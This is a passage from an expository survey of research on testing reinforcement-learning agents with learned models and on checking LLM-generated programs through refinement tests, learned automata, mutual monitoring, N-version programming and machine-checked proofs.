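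The benchmark does not show how well Aichernig's methods compare. Kang and colleagues excluded the 2022 testing method under a rule against methods that lacked public code or were hard to replicate, and the 2024 repair method because they considered it too complex and too specific to its scenarios. The code for the 2024 paper is public (*Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2024), so a direct comparison may still be possible. The repair methods also differ, since Kang and colleagues retrained on crashes and the Graz group retrained on correct behaviour near crashes. Still, the benchmark gives good reason to check a repaired agent with tests that were not used in the repair.

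### Learning a Markov decision process from runs

A tester can use a Markov decision process (MDP) of the environment to calculate which actions carry the most risk. The IOALERGIA algorithm learns such a model from recorded runs. Like the passive learning in AALpy, it merges states, but it must use frequencies in those runs to decide whether two states are alike.

1. Write each run as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, and join runs with the same beginning into a tree. Record how many runs pass along each branch.
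2. Compare pairs of nodes. Merge two nodes if the observations that follow them do not differ significantly in frequency.
3. Make a node a separate state of the model if it is not compatible with any existing state.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities.

In the standard test, an observation that followed f₁ of n₁ visits to one node and f₂ of n₂ visits to the other does not prevent a merge if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/ε)),

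where ε sets how strict the test is. Suppose the robot slipped in 10 of 100 attempts at one spot on the ledge and in 30 of 100 at another. With ε = 0.005, the right-hand side is about 0.35. The difference is only 0.2, so the algorithm merges the two spots and gives both a 20 per cent risk. With 1,000 attempts at each spot and the same slip rates, the limit falls to 0.11 and the spots stay separate. Too little data can therefore hide a dangerous state inside an average.

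Continuous observations must be grouped before a model is learned from them. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, each observation consists of eight real numbers, and none of about 560,000 recorded observations occurred twice, so using them directly would give a model with as many states. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) reduce each observation to fewer numbers, using either hand-chosen features or linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the combinations of numbers that best predict the agent's actions. They then group similar observations with k-means clustering and give IOALERGIA the cluster labels, plus labels for the start, the goal and bad endings. The algorithm can still split a cluster into several states if what happens afterwards differs.

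The researchers learn the first model from 2,500 runs by an already trained agent. A model checker computes the policy most likely to reach the goal in that model, and the researchers try the policy in the actual environment. They add the new runs to the data, learn a better model and repeat the process, usually for 25 rounds of 50 runs each. The table shows the results for Lunar Lander and for Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

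| Task | Reduction | Clusters | States in model | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | By hand | 512 | 1,122 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | LDA | 512 | 1,100 | 35% |
| Acrobot, within 130 steps | By hand | 256 | 472 | 82% |
| Acrobot, within 130 steps | LDA | 256 | 482 | 35% |

Models of nearly the same size differ greatly in usefulness, so the number of states is a poor guide to what the abstraction has lost. More clusters helped on the two simpler tasks, MountainCar and balancing a pole, but slowed learning. These results support the premise that a finite model can describe the environment well enough to control it, but they do not show that the model contains every route to a crash. LDA poses a particular problem for safety testing because it keeps the information that predicts the agent's actions, so it may discard a warning sign that the agent ignores.

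Learned models can also help the agent itself. In 2023, Muškardin, Tappler, Aichernig and Pill used them to guide agents that observe only part of their environment. For example, an agent that sees only the reply "none" from the toy broker cannot tell whether the broker is off or permanently locked. A model that tracks the whole exchange can supply the missing information.

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) uses learned models to block overly risky actions while an agent trains. The paper is by Aichernig's collaborators, not Aichernig himself.

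### Comparing agents in risky situations

In *Differential Safety Testing of Deep RL Agents Enabled by Automata Learning*, which TU Graz lists among its 2024 publications, Tappler and Aichernig use a learned model to steer different agents into risky situations and compare statistically how often they fail. In principle, the steering requires only changing the target in the calculation above, so that the model checker finds the actions most likely to reach a bad state instead of the goal. The agent under test takes over before a crash becomes unavoidable, and the tester records whether it recovers.

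The comparison has to be statistical because chance affects every run. If one agent fails 12 of 100 tests and another fails 20, the difference proves little, since two equally safe agents would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. With 120 and 200 failures in 1,000 tests each, the probability of a gap at least that large is about one in a million. The method in *Learning from the Test* (2026), which looks for catastrophic failures and suboptimal behaviour in a single agent, assumes that both the policy and the environment are deterministic, which is reasonable for some simulators but not for the icy ledge.

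Unlike the comparison of MQTT brokers, this method can reveal a fault that all the systems share, because a crash is a failure whatever the other agents do. It also depends less on the fourth premise, that a verdict on the model also holds for the system. The tester uses the model only to choose a situation, then observes whether the real agent crashes or recovers in the real environment. An observed crash is valid evidence even if the model is poor, though the tester still has to check that a better agent could have avoided it.

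A low failure rate depends much more on the model. If the model has merged the two spots on the ledge, the tester has no reason to prefer the one where the robot slips three times as often. A ranking of agents has the same weakness. A model learned from one agent's runs will describe the places that agent visits, but may lack the places where another agent fails. Every recorded crash would be real, but the agent with fewer crashes might only have faced easier tests.

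## Checking programs written by language models

In Aichernig's work on language models, the system under test is a program that a model has written, not the model itself. The program is ordinary software, so a tester can read it, run it as often as necessary and usually get the same output for the same input. The difficulty is that people may use the code without anyone having understood it.

In *AI Assisted Programming (AISoLA 2025 Track Introduction)*, which introduces a series of conference talks, Ahrendt, Aichernig and Havelund (2026) warn that language models produce the most probable output given their training data, with no guarantee that the code is correct, safe or secure. Programmers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions, so human review is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

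### Refinement checked by tests

Aichernig's main collaborator in this work is Klaus Havelund, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *AI-Assisted Programming with Test-based Refinement*, Aichernig and Havelund (2024) had ChatGPT build a program in steps, from a very simple version to a more detailed one. The detailed version refines the simple one if the simple version could also produce all of its observable behavior.

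The example, from a textbook on formal modelling, is a controller for cars travelling between the mainland and an island. The simple version leaves out the bridge and stores only n, the number of cars on the island, which may not exceed d. The detailed version adds a one-lane bridge and stores the number of cars driving to the island (a), on it (b) and driving back (c). Because traffic can go only one way at a time, a and c are never both above zero. A mapping f connects the versions by setting n = a + b + c.

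To prove the refinement, one shows that for every valid state s of the detailed version

N₁(f(s)) = f(N₂(s)),

where N₂ is a step of the detailed program and N₁ is the matching step of the simple one. Suppose a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, so n = 3. If another car drives onto the bridge, a rises to 2 and n to 4, and the totals still agree. If the car on the bridge reaches the island instead, a falls to 0, b rises to 3 and n stays at 3, because the simple version has no bridge. A program that took the car off the bridge but forgot to add it to the island would have a total of 2, which breaks the equation.

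Such proofs are hard for people to carry out, even with automated tools, so Aichernig and Havelund test the equation instead. In property-based testing, the tester states a general rule and a tool checks it on randomly generated inputs. ScalaCheck, the tool they use, generates 100 inputs by default. If a fault affects 1 per cent of the generated states, 100 tests would miss it about 37 per cent of the time. With a limit of ten cars, the detailed controller has only 121 valid states, so a tester could check them all instead of sampling.

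ChatGPT wrote the tests as well as the program. Aichernig and Havelund anticipate the objection that the tests then need checking too. They reply that people should review the tests, and that a short general property is easier to review than the code it tests.

The tests needed review. One generated property tested nothing, and others reported a failure whenever the program correctly refused a car. One accepted property always starts with a full island, so its 100 tests check that the controller turns a car away but never that it lets one in.

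A more worrying error appeared in a second, object-oriented version of the controller. ChatGPT's program took a departing car off the island without adding it to the mainland. The test that ChatGPT then wrote checked that the number of cars on the mainland stayed the same, so it contained the same mistake as the program. Aichernig and Havelund spotted the error in the test and had ChatGPT correct it. The corrected test failed, and ChatGPT repaired the program from the error message alone. This supports their view that tests are worth reading, but it also shows that a passing test is weak evidence of correctness when the same model wrote both the program and the test.

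The object-oriented version took 80 prompts, 56 of them for the refinement test, while the first version took 17. The first version kept the condition and effect of each move in one place, while the object-oriented version spread a single move over several classes, which made the code harder for the researchers to check and perhaps harder for ChatGPT to write. Each figure comes from one small program and the ChatGPT of the time, so the ratio is weak evidence about current models. Aichernig and Havelund warned that better models could quickly make such results obsolete.

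### Learning what a generated program does

A reference that does not come from the language model avoids matching mistakes. Cheng Wang, Florian Lorber, Edi Muškardin and Aichernig based their evaluation of language models on such a reference. Ahrendt and colleagues summarize the method.

1. Take a Mealy machine as the correct specification. The first experiments used randomly generated ones.
2. Translate it automatically into a description in ordinary language.
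3. Have a language model write a Python program from the description.
4. Use AALpy to learn a Mealy machine of what the program does.
5. Compare the two machines. The comparison gives a similarity score, and the language model can use any counterexamples to repair the program.

The reference specification also helps to find faults. Suppose it is the toy broker that locks after the second "closed", and the language model leaves out the lock. AALpy learns a two-state machine from the program, and comparing this with the five-state specification gives the counterexample ccccc without relying on a random test to find it. It is much harder to find a lock that the language model has added to a specification without one, because AALpy's first hypothesis then matches the specification and only further testing of the program can reveal the lock. The method is therefore better at finding missing behaviour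 than unwanted additions, which matters if the concern is a hidden back door.

A tester who has the specification could also generate tests directly from it, without learning a model. Learning a model shows what the faulty program does instead and how far it departs from the specification. The score for that departure must be defined carefully, though. If it were the share of five-input sequences with matching outputs, the broker that lacks a lock, its main safety feature, would still score 31/32, or 97 per cent.

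The group presented the work in Rhodes on 4 November 2025 in an invited talk, *Formal Verification of AI-based Code Generation in Model-Driven Development*. Ahrendt and colleagues report that four popular language models differed in accuracy and robustness, but they give no scores. Random machines are a demanding test because a language model cannot reuse familiar programs. But a description generated from a machine can be complete, and people's requirements seldom are, so the test leaves out a common source of error. In the bridge example, the rule that "the number of cars on bridge and island is limited" did not make clear which cars counted towards the limit, and Aichernig and Havelund had to decide themselves.

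### Programs that monitor each other

*Correct-ish by Design*, published in October 2025, describes Aichernig and Havelund's second joint experiment. TU Graz lists it among the selected papers of the AISoLA 2024 conference. The experiment concerns SAFER, a NASA backpack with 24 nitrogen thrusters that lets an astronaut who has drifted away fly back to the spacecraft. This time Aichernig and Havelund started from a formal specification, generated Python code from it and checked the code with property-based tests. They also had two separately generated programs monitor each other.

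SAFER has long served as an exercise in formal modelling. Agerholm and Larsen modelled it in the specification language VDM-SL in *SAFERSL* in 1997. In an object-oriented version of the model, Agerholm requires that at most four thrusters fire at once and that certain pairs, such as B1 and F1, never fire together. A property-based test can check both rules for thousands of random positions of the hand controller. But a program that never fires any thruster also satisfies both rules, even though it would leave the astronaut adrift.

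A second program can expose that kind of failure. If both programs receive the same inputs and the specification allows only one correct output, any difference between their outputs means at least one program is wrong. The comparison can continue while the system is in use, so the astronaut's commands also serve as tests, including commands that no tester thought to try.

The rate of disagreement also gives a lower limit on the programs' average failure rate. If two programs disagree on 2 of every 1,000 inputs, their failure rates must add up to at least 0.2 per cent, so the average is at least 0.1 per cent. The rate of disagreement gives no upper limit, because the monitor cannot detect a failure when both programs make the same mistake.

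Aichernig and Havelund predict that continuous monitoring will "complement and eventually supersede upfront verification", meaning checks made before a program goes into use. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) gives a reason to expect monitoring at least to complement these checks. Formal verification depends on complete models and fixed assumptions, which are hard to supply for autonomous systems in open environments, whereas a monitor checks what actually happens. Ferrando proposes using monitors as guardrails for language models. The language models can in turn help translate requirements into formal rules.

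Other work presented alongside Aichernig's combines the two kinds of check. ChekProp, a tool by Khashayar Etemadi and colleagues, uses a language model to write property-based tests that engineers run before deployment and then as monitors afterward. Itay Cohen, Havelund and Doron Peled use a language model to write monitors from requirements in ordinary language. When a requirement is ambiguous, their tool offers several readings and refines them with the user's feedback.

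Monitoring can replace earlier checks only if the system can also respond usefully to an alarm. When two SAFER programs disagree during a spacewalk, the system still has to decide which thrusters to fire, and with only two programs there is no majority to follow. Switching off is not an obvious solution, because the astronaut may be drifting away from the spacecraft. A web service can often cancel the request or return to an older version, so the prediction is more plausible for web services than for SAFER, the system on which Aichernig and Havelund tried the idea.

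### When both programs are wrong

Running several versions of a program and comparing their results is an old idea called N-version programming. It works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same requirements, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 of the test cases, at least two versions failed, about ten times as many cases as independent failures would have produced.

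Shared faults can remove most of the benefit of a second program. Suppose each of two programs fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. If half of each program's failures come from a shared fault that produces the same wrong output in both, the monitor misses an error on about one input in 2,000, or 500 times as often.

Language models may make shared faults more likely. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a June 2026 discussion on a system safety mailing list, one contributor argues that the models learn common defects from existing code. ChatGPT made the same mistake in both the bridge program and its test, which also suggests that shared faults are more likely, although it wrote the test after the program in the same conversation. Two programs generated separately should be less alike.

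Varied programs are also much easier to produce than when they required 27 students. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and examines groups of three programs that decide by majority vote. On average, the groups were more reliable than single programs, which is good evidence that voting helps. But the programs could still share many faults, so their agreement does not establish that they are right.

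Two programs can fail on different inputs for the same reason, so counting joint failures can understate how dependent the programs are. For example, two bridge controllers might both misunderstand the limit on cars, but one might fail when the island is full and the other when the bridge is full. A monitor would catch those particular failures, but they would not be counted as joint failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve models and 224 programming problems in five languages, therefore adds a manual analysis of the underlying faults.

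### Cheaper proofs

The other challenge to the prediction is that upfront verification may become easy enough to keep. Aichernig and Havelund replaced proofs with tests in 2024 because proofs were hard for people to carry out. That reason is much weaker if a language model can write the proof and a separate program can check it. The checker rejects any step that does not follow, so a bad attempt wastes computing time but does not let a faulty program through. It also does not matter if the same model writes both the program and its proof, whereas using the same model for both was the weakness of the generated tests.

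Several projects work this way. Jonas Schiffl, Samuel Teuber and Bernhard Beckert, whose talk was in the same 2025 conference track, have a language model fill in formally specified outlines of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Two verification tools then check the result against the specification. Alexandra Mendes uses language models to supply the intermediate claims that the Dafny verification system often needs to complete a proof. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents write security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof.

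A proof can establish only that the program meets its specification. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that somebody must write a complete and flawless specification before an AI-generated system can be proved correct. Many everyday programs have no such specification, although SAFER did. Mutual monitoring is limited in the same way, because two programs written from a mistaken specification can behave identically and still be wrong.

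Even if proofs become easier to produce, monitoring can still catch faults that they don't cover. For example, a proof about SAFER's control program may assume that a thruster fires on command, while a monitor with the right sensors can detect that the thruster is stuck. This is a good reason to expect monitoring to complement upfront verification. It gives much less support to the claim that monitoring will replace it, because upfront verification can eliminate programming errors before an astronaut depends on the code.

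Havelund has also continued to work on upfront verification. In *LLM-Assisted Translation and Bounded Model Checking of Python Code*, Shivaji, Havelund and colleagues use a language model to translate Python into C. A bounded model checker then searches the C program's possible runs, up to a fixed length, for violations. The search is rigorous, but the result applies to the Python program only if the translation is faithful. If the language model silently corrects a bug while translating, the checker won't find it in the C program, and it will remain in the Python.
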